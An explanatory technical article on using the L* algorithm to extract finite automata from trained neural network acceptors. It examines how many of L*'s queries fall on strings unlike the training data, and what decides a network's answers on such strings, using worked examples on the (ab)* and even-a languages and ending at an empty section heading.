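# What a neural network's answers on unfamiliar strings mean when L* extracts an automaton from it

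## What does it mean to use a network as the teacher of L*?

L* (Angluin, 1987) is an algorithm that learns a language, meaning a set of strings. Most learning algorithms receive a fixed set of labelled examples, but L* chooses its own strings, asks a "teacher" whether each one belongs to the language, and uses the answers to build a finite automaton, a machine simple enough to draw on paper. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses a trained neural network as the teacher. Networks of this kind carry hundreds or thousands of numbers from one symbol to the next, and a state diagram is much easier to follow than those numbers, from which nobody can read a rule by eye.

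A network returns an answer for every string, even strings unlike any in its training data, and L* treats all these answers alike when it builds the automaton. It is therefore unclear whether the automaton describes the network, the language its trainers had in mind, or neither.

### Strings, automata and acceptors

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a language is any set of strings. Over the alphabet {a, b}, the strings with an even number of a's form a language. It contains bb, abba and the empty string, which has no symbols, but not a or babb.

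A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) decides whether a string belongs to such a language. It has a finite set of states, including a start state and some accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for every state and symbol. The DFA for the even-a language needs two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, its only accepting state. Each a switches the state, and each b leaves it unchanged. On abba, the DFA moves to Odd, stays there for both b's, returns to Even and accepts.

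Two states are enough because only one fact about the string so far matters for what comes later. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, stated compactly in Fica and Otop's *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025), makes this exact. Two prefixes $u$ and $v$ are equivalent for a language $L$ if, for every continuation $w$, the string $uw$ is in $L$ exactly when $vw$ is. If there are finitely many equivalence classes, the language is regular, and the classes are the states of its smallest DFA. The language of balanced brackets has infinitely many classes, because three open brackets need a different ending from four, and the same is true of any two different counts. No DFA can therefore recognise it.

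An acceptor is a network that reads a string and outputs accept or reject. (*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) calls any machine that does this a "recognizer".) A recurrent acceptor reads one symbol at a time and keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates with each symbol: $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. After the last symbol, a classifier uses the final hidden state to accept or reject the string. As in a DFA, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. But the hidden state is a vector of real numbers that may take infinitely many values, so there may be no DFA that recognizes the network language.

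Here, the "network language" is the set of all strings that the trained network accepts. The target language is the set its trainers wanted it to accept. Training on examples moves the network towards the target, but does not guarantee that the two sets will be the same.

### The two queries, and what L* guarantees

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, formally defines the queries. In a membership query, the learner presents one string and the teacher says whether it is in the language. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects. Angluin calls a teacher that can answer both a "minimally adequate teacher".

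L* alternates between membership and equivalence queries. It makes membership queries until the answers, which it keeps in a table of prefixes and suffixes, determine an automaton. It then proposes that automaton, uses any counterexample to refine the table, and stops when the teacher accepts the automaton. If the teacher's language is regular and every reply is correct, the result is the minimal automaton, which has the fewest states of any automaton for that language. The running time is polynomial in the number of those states and the length of the longest counterexample. By contrast, finding the smallest DFA that fits a fixed set of labelled examples is NP-hard, as *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes. L* avoids this difficulty by choosing its own queries, but membership queries alone would not be enough, because infinitely many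 regular languages agree with any finite list of answers.

When a network is the teacher, membership queries take very little computation, because the learner just runs the network on the string and takes its output. The reply is correct by definition if the language being learned is the network language, and the target language plays no part. Angluin had human experts in mind, and gave the example of asking one to classify simulated X-rays of potential tumours. An expert shown a meaningless smudge can say that it isn't an X-ray, but an acceptor must either accept or reject whatever string it is given.

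Equivalence queries are much harder, because answering one means determining whether the automaton and the network agree on infinitely many strings. Fica and Otop point out that equivalence between an arbitrary program and an automaton is undecidable, and Weiss and colleagues say the problem is likely intractable for recurrent acceptors. Extraction methods therefore approximate the answer.

To approximate equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues divide the space of the network's hidden states into finitely many regions, treat each region as one state, and build a second automaton from the network's transitions between regions. They then compare it with the automaton that L* proposes. If the two automata disagree on a string, the researchers run the network on it. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, the division into regions is too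 coarse, so they split a region and restart the comparison. Every counterexample is therefore real, but a "yes" can be wrong because the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network. For some networks the process continued past 30,000 states, so the researchers set time and size limits and kept the last automaton L* had proposed.

The other approximation is sampling, which Angluin had already described in 1988: draw strings at random and look for a disagreement. It needs no access to hidden states. da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use it to extract grammars for bracketed languages from transformers, which have no recurrent hidden state to divide up. At the $i$-th equivalence query they draw

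$$n(i) = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

samples. Suppose the proposed automaton disagrees with the network on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the sampling distribution. The chance that $n$ draws all miss the disagreement is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$, which is below $e^{-\epsilon n}$, and for this $n$ that equals $\delta/2^i$. Added up over all the queries, the chance of ever accepting such an automaton stays below $\delta$. With $\epsilon$ at 1% and $\delta$ at 5%, the first query takes 369 draws and the tenth takes 993.

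This guarantee is easy to obtain, but it holds only for the distribution the samples were drawn from. The automaton may be wrong on every string that has probability zero under that distribution.

### New, rare and unfamiliar strings

Suppose researchers train an acceptor on the even-a language. They generate 10,000 training strings, picking each string's length uniformly from 1 to 20 and tossing a fair coin for each symbol. They label each string by counting its a's.

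Those 10,000 strings are the training sample. The training support is the set of strings that the procedure could have produced, here all 2,097,150 strings of one to twenty a's and b's. The sample covers less than half a percent of the support. A held-out test string is another draw from the same procedure. If it has twenty symbols, it is almost certainly absent from the sample, so it is new to the network. It is not unfamiliar, though, because it comes from the same source and resembles the strings in the sample.

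Some strings in the support are rare. A typical string of twenty symbols has about ten a's, and strings with at most one a turn up roughly once in a million draws, so the sample very probably contains none of them.

A string is unfamiliar if it lies outside the support of the training distribution. It may be too long (here, over twenty symbols), or it may contain a symbol that never occurs in training, such as a c, even if the network has an input for it. It may also contain an excluded pattern. If the researchers had discarded every string containing bbb, for example, abbba would be unfamiliar despite having only five symbols. The empty string is also unfamiliar in this set-up, and it is the first string L* queries.

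Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, make the same distinctions for machine learning in general. The test distribution may match the training distribution. It may have the same support but different weights, in which case guarantees exist if the ratio between the two densities is bounded. Or it may give positive probability to a set of inputs that had probability zero in training, in which case the error can be arbitrarily large unless some further structure helps. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) explains the difference by noting that the ideal prediction for an input $x$, $p(y|x) = p(x,y)/p(x)$, is undefined where $p(x)$ is zero.

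In practice, the line between rare and unfamiliar strings is less sharp than the definition suggests. If the researchers' procedure had instead ended each string with probability 1/20 after every symbol, its support would include every non-empty string of a's and b's, and only the empty string over that alphabet would count as unfamiliar. But a string of 500 symbols or more would come up about once in 130 billion draws, so for a network trained on 10,000 examples, it would effectively be outside the support.

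A network can also get familiar kinds of strings wrong. In *MLRegTest*, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network on 1,800 regular languages and tested them on strings both within the training length and beyond it. Some test strings were random, and others came in pairs that differ by a single edit, with only one string of each pair in the language. The networks generally did worse on the pairs, and van der Poel and colleagues warn that good scores on random strings can mislead researchers into thinking a network has learned the right rule.

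### Three readings of the same automaton

An extracted automaton can be judged by its fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the network, and its accuracy, which is how often it agrees with the target language. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines both measures for rules extracted from neural networks. Each is a probability over some distribution of strings, so neither figure means much unless the distribution is known.

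Suppose the even-a network is right on every string of up to twenty symbols and accepts every longer string. Its network language is regular, but the smallest automaton for it has 41 states because it must track length as well as parity. On strings from the training procedure, both this automaton and the two-state one have perfect fidelity and accuracy. On random strings of thirty symbols, the 41-state automaton has 100% fidelity and 50% accuracy, while the two-state automaton has 50% fidelity and 100% accuracy. L* proposes the two-state automaton first. If the strings for the equivalence query come from the training procedure, no counterexample can appear, and L* stops there. With exact equivalence queries, it would continue until it found the 41-state automaton.

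An extracted automaton can be read as the network's mechanism, with its states standing for stages that the computation passes through. Two facts support this reading: every answer in the table comes from the network, and in the method of Weiss and colleagues, each state of the final automaton rests on concrete inputs that require it. But matching outputs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a different mechanism could produce the same outputs. For example, the 41-state machine contains a counter, while the network may only have one component of its hidden state that rises slightly with each symbol until it crosses a threshold.

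The automaton can also be read as a description of the target language without the network's errors. Training pushed the network towards that language, and L* always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far, so the network's small errors may not appear in it. Zhou notes that many researchers have found extracted rules to generalise better than the networks they came from.

The remaining possibility is that part of the automaton reflects responses that the training data did not determine. A second network with the same training data but different random starting weights might reject all the long strings and fit the data just as well. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that, in numerical prediction, infinitely many processes agree to within a fixed tolerance on any finite training window and diverge outside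 it. If so, 39 of the 41 states are the result of chance in one training run.

The choice matters most to someone who wants the automaton as an explanation. Zhou separates the goal of finding a good rule for the task, which should be judged by accuracy alone, from the goal of understanding the network, which should be judged by fidelity alone. Researchers had treated these as one goal. For understanding the network, a rule more accurate than the network is a defect, since it hides the network's mistakes. da Silva and Yovine plan to extract a symbolic stand-in for networks used where failures do real harm, and to reason about the stand-in. An engineer who did so with the two-state machine would expect the network to reject a thirty-symbol string with an odd number of a's, but the network would accept it. With the 41-state machine, the engineer would predict this network correctly, but might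 also conclude that the task has a length limit, or that a retrained network would show the same one. Neither diagram shows which transitions rest on strings that the training procedure could have produced.

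## Which strings does L* ask about, and how many resemble the training data?

*The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey of learning with classical and quantum queries, calls membership queries "out-of-distribution" because the learner may query any string.

L* keeps a record called the observation table, which determines almost every string it asks about. Each of these strings consists of a prefix, at most one extra symbol, and a suffix.

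### How the observation table produces queries

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, and *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) sets it out step by step. L* keeps a set $P$ of prefixes and a set $S$ of suffixes, which both start with only the empty string, ε. Its table has a row for every prefix in $P$ and for every such prefix followed by one more symbol, and a column for every suffix in $S$. The cell in row $p$ and column $s$ holds the teacher's answer on the string $ps$.

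The prefixes in $P$ are candidate states, and the suffixes in $S$ are tests that tell states apart. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two prefixes lead to the same state if no continuation separates them. L* cannot try every continuation, so it treats two prefixes as the same state if no suffix in $S$ separates them. The rows for prefixes extended by one symbol show where each transition leads.

Before L* proposes an automaton, the table must pass two checks:

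- It must be closed, meaning that every row with an extra symbol matches the row of some prefix in $P$. If one has no match, L* has found a transition into a state it doesn't have yet. It adds that string to $P$ and asks about the string's own one-symbol extensions.
- It must be consistent, meaning that two prefixes in $P$ with the same row still have the same row after any further symbol. If a symbol $x$ followed by a suffix $s$ separates them, L* adds $xs$ to $S$ and fills in the new column.

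Each distinct row then becomes a state. Reading $x$ in the state for prefix $p$ leads to the state whose row matches that of $px$, and a state accepts if its entry in the ε column is "accept". If the teacher returns a counterexample, L* adds it and all its prefixes to $P$ and repeats the checks.

With an alphabet of $k$ symbols, the table has $1 + k|P|$ rows and $(1 + k|P|)|S|$ cells. Some cells share a query. For example, the prefix $a$ with the suffix $b$ gives the same string as the prefix $ab$ with the empty suffix.

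### Why L* cannot skip the silly strings

A DFA needs a next state for every pair of state and symbol, so L* has to try every symbol after every prefix in $P$, whether or not the continuation makes sense.

Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple email addresses over an alphabet of 38 symbols. L*'s first table for this network has 39 strings, ε and each single symbol. The generator for the training data joined two sequences of two to eight characters with an @ and added an ending such as .com, so its shortest address has nine symbols. The researchers made negative examples by editing addresses in up to nine places. A one-symbol string could appear in training only if the edits deleted nearly the whole address.

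With a larger alphabet, L* queries more strings that don't resemble the training data. Fernando and colleagues tested L* on dates in DD/MM/YY format over an alphabet of 256 symbols. Only a few of those symbols can begin a date, but L* tries all 256 at the start and again in every other state it finds.

Outside knowledge can reduce the number of queries. Fica and Otop give the learner rewriting rules, such as a rule that closing a connection twice has the same effect as closing it once, and the learner infers some answers from them instead of asking. But someone has to supply the rules, and a wrong rule can stop L* from finding the right automaton.

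### A complete run on (ab)*

The language (ab)* contains ε, ab, abab and so on. Suppose researchers train a network only on prefixes of the endless string ababab…, labeling even-length prefixes "accept" and odd-length ones "reject". The training support then contains ε, a, ab, aba and so on. None of these strings starts with b or has the same symbol twice in a row.

L* asks about ε, a and b. A network that fits its training data accepts ε and rejects a, but the data say nothing about b. The row for a has no match in $P$, so L* adds a to $P$ and asks about aa and ab. The network accepts ab, and again the data leave aa open. After these five queries the table is closed and consistent whatever the network answered on b and aa, and L* proposes one of four automata:

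| Answer on b | Answer on aa | Strings that the two-state automaton accepts |
|---|---|---|
| reject | reject | those with an odd number of b's after the last a, or an even number of b's and no a |
| reject | accept | those of even length |
| accept | reject | those that do not end in a |
| accept | accept | those that end in an even number of a's, zero included |

All four automata classify every string in the training support correctly. The network's answers on two unfamiliar strings determine which one L* builds. None of the four recognizes (ab)*, which needs three states.

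Now suppose the network actually computes (ab)*. It rejects both b and aa, so L* proposes the automaton in the top row. As with the even-a network, the run would end here if we sampled only from the training support. A wider search finds bb, which the automaton accepts and the network rejects. They agree on all shorter strings.

L* adds b and bb to $P$, so it must ask about four new strings: ba, bb, bba and bbb. The network rejects them all. The prefixes a and b now have the same row, but ab is in the language and bb is not, so the table is inconsistent. L* fixes this by adding the suffix b, which means asking about five more strings: aab, abb, bab, bbab and bbbb. The finished table is below, with 1 for accept, 0 for reject and a star for strings in the training support.

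| Prefix | Prefix alone | Prefix followed by b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1* | 0 | Start |
| a | 0* | 1* | Open |
| b | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| bb | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| aa | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| ab | 1* | 0 | Start |
| ba | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| bba | 0 | 0 | Dead |
| bbb | 0 | 0 | Dead |

This gives the correct three-state automaton. The 18 cells hold 14 distinct strings, and only three of them (ε, a and ab) are in the training support.

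The automaton has six transitions. Training strings use two, the a from Start to Open and the b from Open back to Start. The other four lead into Dead or stay there, and no training string reaches that state. Even the b back to Start depends partly on an unfamiliar string, abb. L* identifies ab with ε because their rows match, which requires the network to reject abb as it rejects b. If the network had accepted abb, L* would have made ab a separate state.

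Other versions of L* ask fewer questions. *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) compares the original, which adds the prefixes of a counterexample as rows, with later versions that add suffixes as columns. Weiss and colleagues use a version that adds one suffix. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (2026) describes a binary search that finds such a suffix in a number of queries logarithmic in the counterexample's length. On the (ab)* network, the one-suffix version asks about 11 distinct strings, and the original asks about 14. Both ask about the same three strings in the support.

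All 11 unfamiliar strings in the original run are also what Fernando and colleagues call dead prefixes, strings that are outside the language and that no continuation can bring back in. Many parsers (programs that check whether an input is well formed) report when they reach a dead prefix, and the learner that Fernando and colleagues built uses this report to fill in the answers for all its continuations without asking. It needs six queries on this example. An acceptor gives only "accept" or "reject", so L* has to keep asking about dead prefixes.

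The share of familiar strings is low because of both L* and the narrow range of strings in the training data. Weiss and colleagues trained a network on the same language, written with 1 and 0, using 613 strings, eight of them in the language. The training strings had lengths 0 to 13, 16, 19 and 22. A set with all 63 strings of up to five symbols and fifty strings of each of the eleven longer lengths would also have exactly 613. If the set was made up this way, the network trained on all 14 strings above, since none has more than four symbols.

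The result there depended on negative examples, which are not always available. In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues also build acceptors from positive examples alone, by training a network to predict the next symbol. The training data for such a network contains no strings that break the pattern.

### Unfamiliar patterns, symbols and lengths

In the (ab)* run, all 11 unfamiliar strings are short and use only a and b, but their patterns are unfamiliar because they start with b or have the same symbol twice in a row. L* produces such patterns immediately because it tries every symbol after every prefix. The support contains only one of the $2^k$ strings with $k$ symbols, so nearly any departure from that string produces an unfamiliar pattern.

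Whether a pattern counts as unfamiliar can depend on fine details of the training procedure. The email network of Weiss and colleagues wrongly accepted 25.net, which has no @. The researchers' edits could produce this string by deleting three characters from an address such as 25@ab.net, so by the strict definition it is a rare string, even though it looks like a pattern from outside the training data.

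L* asks about unfamiliar symbols only if the researchers include them in its alphabet. Suppose they add c to the alphabet for the (ab)* network, which was trained on strings without c. L* then starts with seven queries, because it must also ask about c and ac. The training data leaves four of the seven answers open, so 16 two-state automata fit the data, up from four. The correct three-state automaton has nine transitions, and training strings still use only two. This kind of unfamiliarity is the easiest to avoid, because the researchers can leave c out, but then the automaton doesn't classify strings that contain it.

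L* usually asks about strings of unfamiliar length later in a run. If the training strings had been at most twenty symbols long, the string of eleven ab's would be unfamiliar for its length alone, but the run above never asks about a string nearly that long.

### How long the queries become

The table's rules limit query length. Let $n$ be the number of states in the smallest automaton for the network language, assuming there is one, and let $m$ be the length of the longest counterexample. Each repair for closedness or consistency creates at least one new distinct row. The table can have at most $n$ distinct rows, because prefixes with different rows lead to different states, so L* makes at most $n-1$ repairs.

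A closedness repair makes the longest prefix at most one symbol longer, and a consistency repair does the same for the longest suffix. A counterexample can bring in a prefix of up to $m$ symbols. Adding the extra symbol in the middle gives

$$\text{longest query} \le m + (n-1) + 1 = m + n.$$

For (ab)*, with $m=2$ and $n=3$, the limit is five symbols, and the longest query had four.

String length matters for the even-a network from earlier, which classifies strings of up to twenty symbols correctly and accepts everything longer. L* first asks about the same five strings, ε, a, b, aa and ab. Only ε is outside the network's training support, and the five answers lead to the two-state automaton. The shortest counterexample has 21 symbols, one more than the longest training string, and the next rows have 22.

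By the time L* has found all 41 states, it must have asked about a string of at least 41 symbols, about twice the length of the longest training string. To separate ε from b, it needs a suffix of exactly twenty symbols with an odd number of a's, which the network rejects on its own but accepts after a b. It also needs a prefix of exactly twenty symbols, the full training length, to reach the state for strings of that length with an odd number of a's. The table combines that prefix, one more symbol and the suffix into a single string of 41 symbols.

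The teacher can keep queries shorter by returning short counterexamples. The shortest string on which two automata disagree has fewer symbols than the automata have states in total, so $m$ stays below $2n$ and queries stay below $3n$. Weiss and colleagues return the shortest counterexample they have, because long ones often made the automaton grow very large without generalising well. On a network trained on balanced brackets, their counterexamples grew from two symbols to about twenty, and most let the automaton handle one more level of nesting. These lengths are well within the range of the training strings, which had up to 73 symbols.

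### Strings that nobody asked about

The finished (ab)* automaton classifies infinitely many strings, but L* asked the network about only 14. It did not ask about 17 of the 31 strings of up to four symbols. L* classifies the strings it didn't ask about by assuming that prefixes with the same row behave alike under every continuation. For example, the prefixes b and bb share a row because the network rejected b, bb and bbb, so L* treats them as one state.

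A network that computes (ab)* but also accepts bbbbb would break that assumption. It would give the same 14 answers, so L* would build the same three-state automaton, which wrongly rejects bbbbb. That rejection comes from L*'s own generalisation, and only an equivalence query that happens to try bbbbb would reveal the error.

The same thing happened in the run above. After five queries, L*'s automaton accepted bb, which L* had not yet queried, but the network rejected it. Preferring the smallest automaton is a reasonable way to guess the answers for unqueried strings, but a network's answers need not follow that principle.

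Strings that the teacher tries during an equivalence query may never enter the table, but if the network and the automaton agree on one, that agreement is still evidence for the automaton's answer on that string. How much evidence there is of this kind depends on which strings the teacher tries.

Wider sampling is not always better. Fernando and colleagues ran their learner with equivalence queries that drew a random length and then random symbols from the 256-symbol alphabet. On arithmetic expressions, JSON and nested brackets, the resulting automata scored zero on F1, which combines the share of accepted strings that belong to the target language with the share of the language's strings that the automaton accepts. Almost every random string was outside the language, so the samples rarely included one the automaton should accept.

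L*'s generalisation can also match a network very well. Weiss and colleagues trained recurrent networks on random ten-state languages, using strings of up to 26 symbols. On 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each, the extracted automata agreed with their networks 99.9% of the time on average. In another set of experiments, though, the extraction stopped at a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language. The three networks in that group agreed with their automata about 93% of the time on average at 1,000 symbols. If the other two automata matched their networks almost perfectly, the two-state one agreed with its network only about 80% of the time.

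A published state diagram may leave out the states that rest on unfamiliar strings. Weiss and colleagues omit rejecting states that a string can never leave, to keep their diagrams readable. Drawn that way, the (ab)* automaton has two states and only the two transitions that the training strings use. The diagram leaves out the Dead state and its four transitions, so a reader can't tell from it that 11 of the 14 queries were about strings the network had no training on.

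## What decides a network's answer on a string unlike anything it was trained on?

A network processes unfamiliar strings the same way it processes training strings. It applies the update $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ to each symbol of bb just as it does to each symbol of abab, and the classifier turns the last hidden state into accept or reject. To find out what an answer is based on, we can trace the string's hidden states and check whether training strings pass through them too.

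If an unfamiliar string $x$ leads to exactly the same hidden state as a training string $y$, the network gives $xw$ and $yw$ the same answer for any continuation $w$, because nothing later in the computation distinguishes them. Its behaviour on $x$ is therefore its trained behaviour on $y$. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) use this principle in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* to build automata directly from recurrent networks, with one state for each distinct hidden vector.

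Two strings rarely lead to exactly the same hidden state, but a network can still treat them alike if the states are close. Many recurrent networks pass the hidden state through tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat towards both ends. If the units have values near −1 or 1, small differences between two states shrink with every symbol. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) describes networks trained on strings of at most 100 characters. Their accuracy on strings of a million characters suggested that their hidden states stayed in the same clusters. The networks therefore probably read each symbol of these unfamiliar strings from a hidden state close to one they had reached in training.

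A string can also lead the network to a hidden state far from any that the training strings produce. Training may have adjusted every parameter in the calculation, but it never used them together in that way.

### One neuron, three different rules

A network with a single neuron is enough to show both cases. Its hidden state is one number $h$, which starts at 1. On reading a symbol σ, the network computes

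$$h' = \tanh(w_\sigma + u\,h),$$

and it accepts if $h > 0$ at the end. Let $w_a = -w$ and $w_b = +w$, with $w \ge 0$, $u \le 0$ and at least one of them nonzero. The training data are the prefixes of ababab… from the (ab)* run, with even lengths labelled "accept" and odd lengths "reject".

Every network of this kind classifies all the training strings correctly. At the start $h$ is positive, so when an a arrives, $-w$ and $uh$ are both zero or negative, and the new state is negative. When the b arrives, $h$ is negative, so $w$ and $uh$ are both zero or positive, and the new state is positive again. These two steps repeat until the string ends.

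Here are the hidden states for three choices of the parameters:

| String | $w=2,\ u=0$ | $w=0,\ u=-3$ | $w=1,\ u=-2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (training) | −0.964 | −0.995 | −0.995 |
| ab (training) | 0.964 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| aba (training) | −0.964 | −0.995 | −0.995 |
| b | 0.964 | −0.995 | −0.762 |
| aa | −0.964 | 0.995 | 0.757 |
| bab | 0.964 | −0.995 | 0.040 |

The network with $w=2$ and $u=0$ ignores its previous state, so only the last symbol matters, and it accepts exactly the strings that do not end in a. The network with $w=0$ and $u=-3$ ignores the symbols and flips the sign of its state at every step, so it accepts the strings of even length. Their answers match two of the four automata that L* could propose after its first five queries. On b, both networks reuse a hidden state from training, but the first reuses the state it reaches on ab and the second reuses the one it reaches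 on a.

The training data cannot separate these two networks because the contributions of the symbol and the previous state always have the same sign there. A b arrives only when $h$ is negative, and an a arrives only when $h$ is positive. Training therefore fixes the sign of the sum but not which contribution is larger in magnitude. On unfamiliar strings the contributions can conflict. When b comes first, the symbol contributes $w$ and the previous state contributes $u$, so the network accepts b exactly when $w$ is larger than $-u$.

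In the network with $w=1$ and $u=-2$, neither contribution dominates. The string b takes it to a state of −0.762, far from where any training string ends. It rejects b and accepts aa, so after five queries L* proposes the even-length automaton, just as it does for the sign-flipping network. But this network accepts bab, which has odd length. After ba its state is 0.480. The final b contributes 1, the previous state contributes −0.960, and tanh of their sum is 0.040. L* records "accept" for bab just as it does for an accepted training string, although bab ends only 0.040 from the boundary between accept and reject and training strings end about 0.995 from it.

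No network in this family recognises (ab)*, whatever $w$ and $u$ are. Reading an "a" from any positive state leads to rejection, and reading a "b" from any other state leads to acceptance. Acceptance and rejection therefore both remain possible after any string, but (ab)* needs a dead state that no continuation can leave. A network can fit every training string and still be unable to compute the target language.

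### Parameters that training never changed

All the parameters in that example took part in training, but some networks also contain parameters that never did.

Suppose a network's alphabet includes the symbol c, but its training strings contain only a's and b's. Weiss and colleagues feed symbols to their networks as one-hot vectors, which are lists of zeros with a single 1 in the symbol's place. The input for c is therefore zero at every training step, so changing the weight on that input would not change the training loss. The weight's gradient is zero, and gradient descent leaves it at its random initial value.

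In the one-neuron network, reading c gives $\tanh(w_c + uh)$. If $u=0$, the answer on every string that ends in c depends on the sign of $w_c$, which was set by the random numbers drawn before training. If $u=-3$ and $w_c$ is small, say 0.1, then c flips the sign of $h$ just as a and b do. The answer then comes from the trained weight $u$, and the untrained $w_c$ hardly matters. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, pulls $w_c$ to zero. The network with $u=0$ then has $h=0$ after any c and rejects every string that ends in c, but only because we defined acceptance as $h>0$.

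Language models have the same problem. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build the vocabulary from different data than they use to train the model, so some tokens rarely occur in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, point out that in many models the input vector of an absent token keeps its initial value except for changes from weight decay. They searched for such tokens partly by looking for unusually short vectors. They then prompted the model to repeat each candidate, and counted the candidate as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1%. Typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was confirmed. GPT-2 Medium had 49 confirmed tokens, while GPT-J, which uses the same vocabulary but different training data, had 200.

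Newer models still have tokens that cause errors. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested whether models can repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. Qwen3.8-27B failed at least one test on 11.86% of its vocabulary. This share can't be compared with Land and Bartolo's, because a model can miscount the characters of a token it has seen many times. *GlitchPatch* then replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text, leaving the model unchanged. This fixed an average of 85% of the faulty tokens across ten models. So for most of these tokens, the rest of the model could handle the text, and the errors came from the token used to represent it.

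A string longer than any in training can also make the network use untrained parameters. A transformer processes all symbols in parallel, so it needs some encoding of each symbol's position, and one option is to learn a separate vector for every position. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, prove that the vectors for positions beyond the longest training string receive no gradient. They stay at their initial values, or shrink towards zero under weight decay.

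Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on strings of 8 to 16 symbols to copy the symbol a fixed number of places before the end. With learned position vectors, accuracy was perfect up to length 16 and about 7% on longer strings, where guessing would give 5%. With rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between two positions, accuracy was still 83% at length 48. The network with learned vectors behaved systematically on longer strings, even though the vectors for the later positions were untrained. Its attention tended to stay on one fixed position inside the training range, wherever the right symbol was.

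A network can be trained on these positions without longer strings. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports that adding a random number between 0 and 400 to all the position indices in each training batch greatly improved performance on long strings, for both nested brackets and parity. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) uses the same idea.

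This matters to L* because its queries can be longer than any training string, like the 41-symbol query to the even-a network. A transformer with learned positions might answer that query using 21 position vectors that training never updated. If its position table ends at twenty, it cannot process the string, so the rule that a network answers every string no longer holds and L* has no cell value to record. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) accordingly calls learned position encodings undefined beyond the training length.

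### How a counter drifts on long strings

A recurrent network has no position vectors, so the length of a string can affect its answer only through the hidden state. If the network sorts strings into a few stable clusters, extra length may not make its answers less accurate. Counting is harder because the network needs a distinguishable hidden state for each count.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a recurrent network with a memory cell, which it updates by

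$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t.$$

The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and $\tilde{c}_t$ lies between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1 and $\tilde{c}_t$ at +1 or −1, the cell counts up and down exactly. The network reaches these values only by saturation, when the inputs to the squashing functions are so large in magnitude that the outputs sit at their limits. In the one-neuron network, small errors shrink at each step. A counter preserves its errors along with its counts, because a mechanism that erased small differences would also erase the difference between one count and the next.

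In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) trained an LSTM on the language $a^nb^n$ (some number of a's followed by the same number of b's), with $n$ up to 100. The network answered correctly up to about $n=256$. Beyond that, it rejected $a^nb^n$ and accepted $a^nb^{n+1}$ until the error grew further. The cause was incomplete saturation, which they illustrate with a counter that goes up by 0.99 at each a and down by only 0.98 at each b.

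If a counter goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98, it ends at $0.01n$ after $n$ of each symbol, which reaches half a step at about $n=50$. A network that accepts whenever the counter ends within half a step of zero can stay correct up to $n=256$ only if its up and down steps differ by no more than about 0.2%. Training required less precision, because a mismatch of 0.4% would have been good enough for every string up to $n=100$.

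El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) ran a larger test with balanced brackets in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*. They trained ten single-cell LSTMs on 10,000 sequences of up to 50 brackets to classify the sequence after every bracket. All ten were perfect on new sequences of the same lengths and almost perfect on lengths 52 to 100. On 100 sequences of 1,000 brackets, none got a whole sequence right, and the first mistake came at about bracket 917 on average.

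These networks drifted in the opposite direction. On 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, the LSTMs mostly failed shortly before the end because their counters returned to zero too early. A forget gate $f_t$ slightly below 1 would have this effect, since the cell would lose a little of its value at each step. If $f_t$ were 0.9999, the counter would reach zero after about 476 of the 500 closing brackets.

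Training has some influence on when the drift shows. El-Naggar and colleagues compared 60 LSTMs from different stages of training, and the loss on short validation strings accounted for about half of the variation in where the first mistake occurred. But *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) describes networks that started from different random weights, ended with similar losses and still failed at different lengths. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) worked out the necessary and sufficient conditions for exact counting in a simpler network, a linear one with one cell, and found that even these networks, trained in the standard way, generally do not meet them.

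When a network accepts $a^{300}b^{301}$, then, it is running an imprecise version of the rule it uses on short strings, not a second rule it learned for long ones. Extraction will often miss this drift because L* tends to work with short strings, as it did on the balanced-bracket network.

### Do far-off answers settle on a constant?

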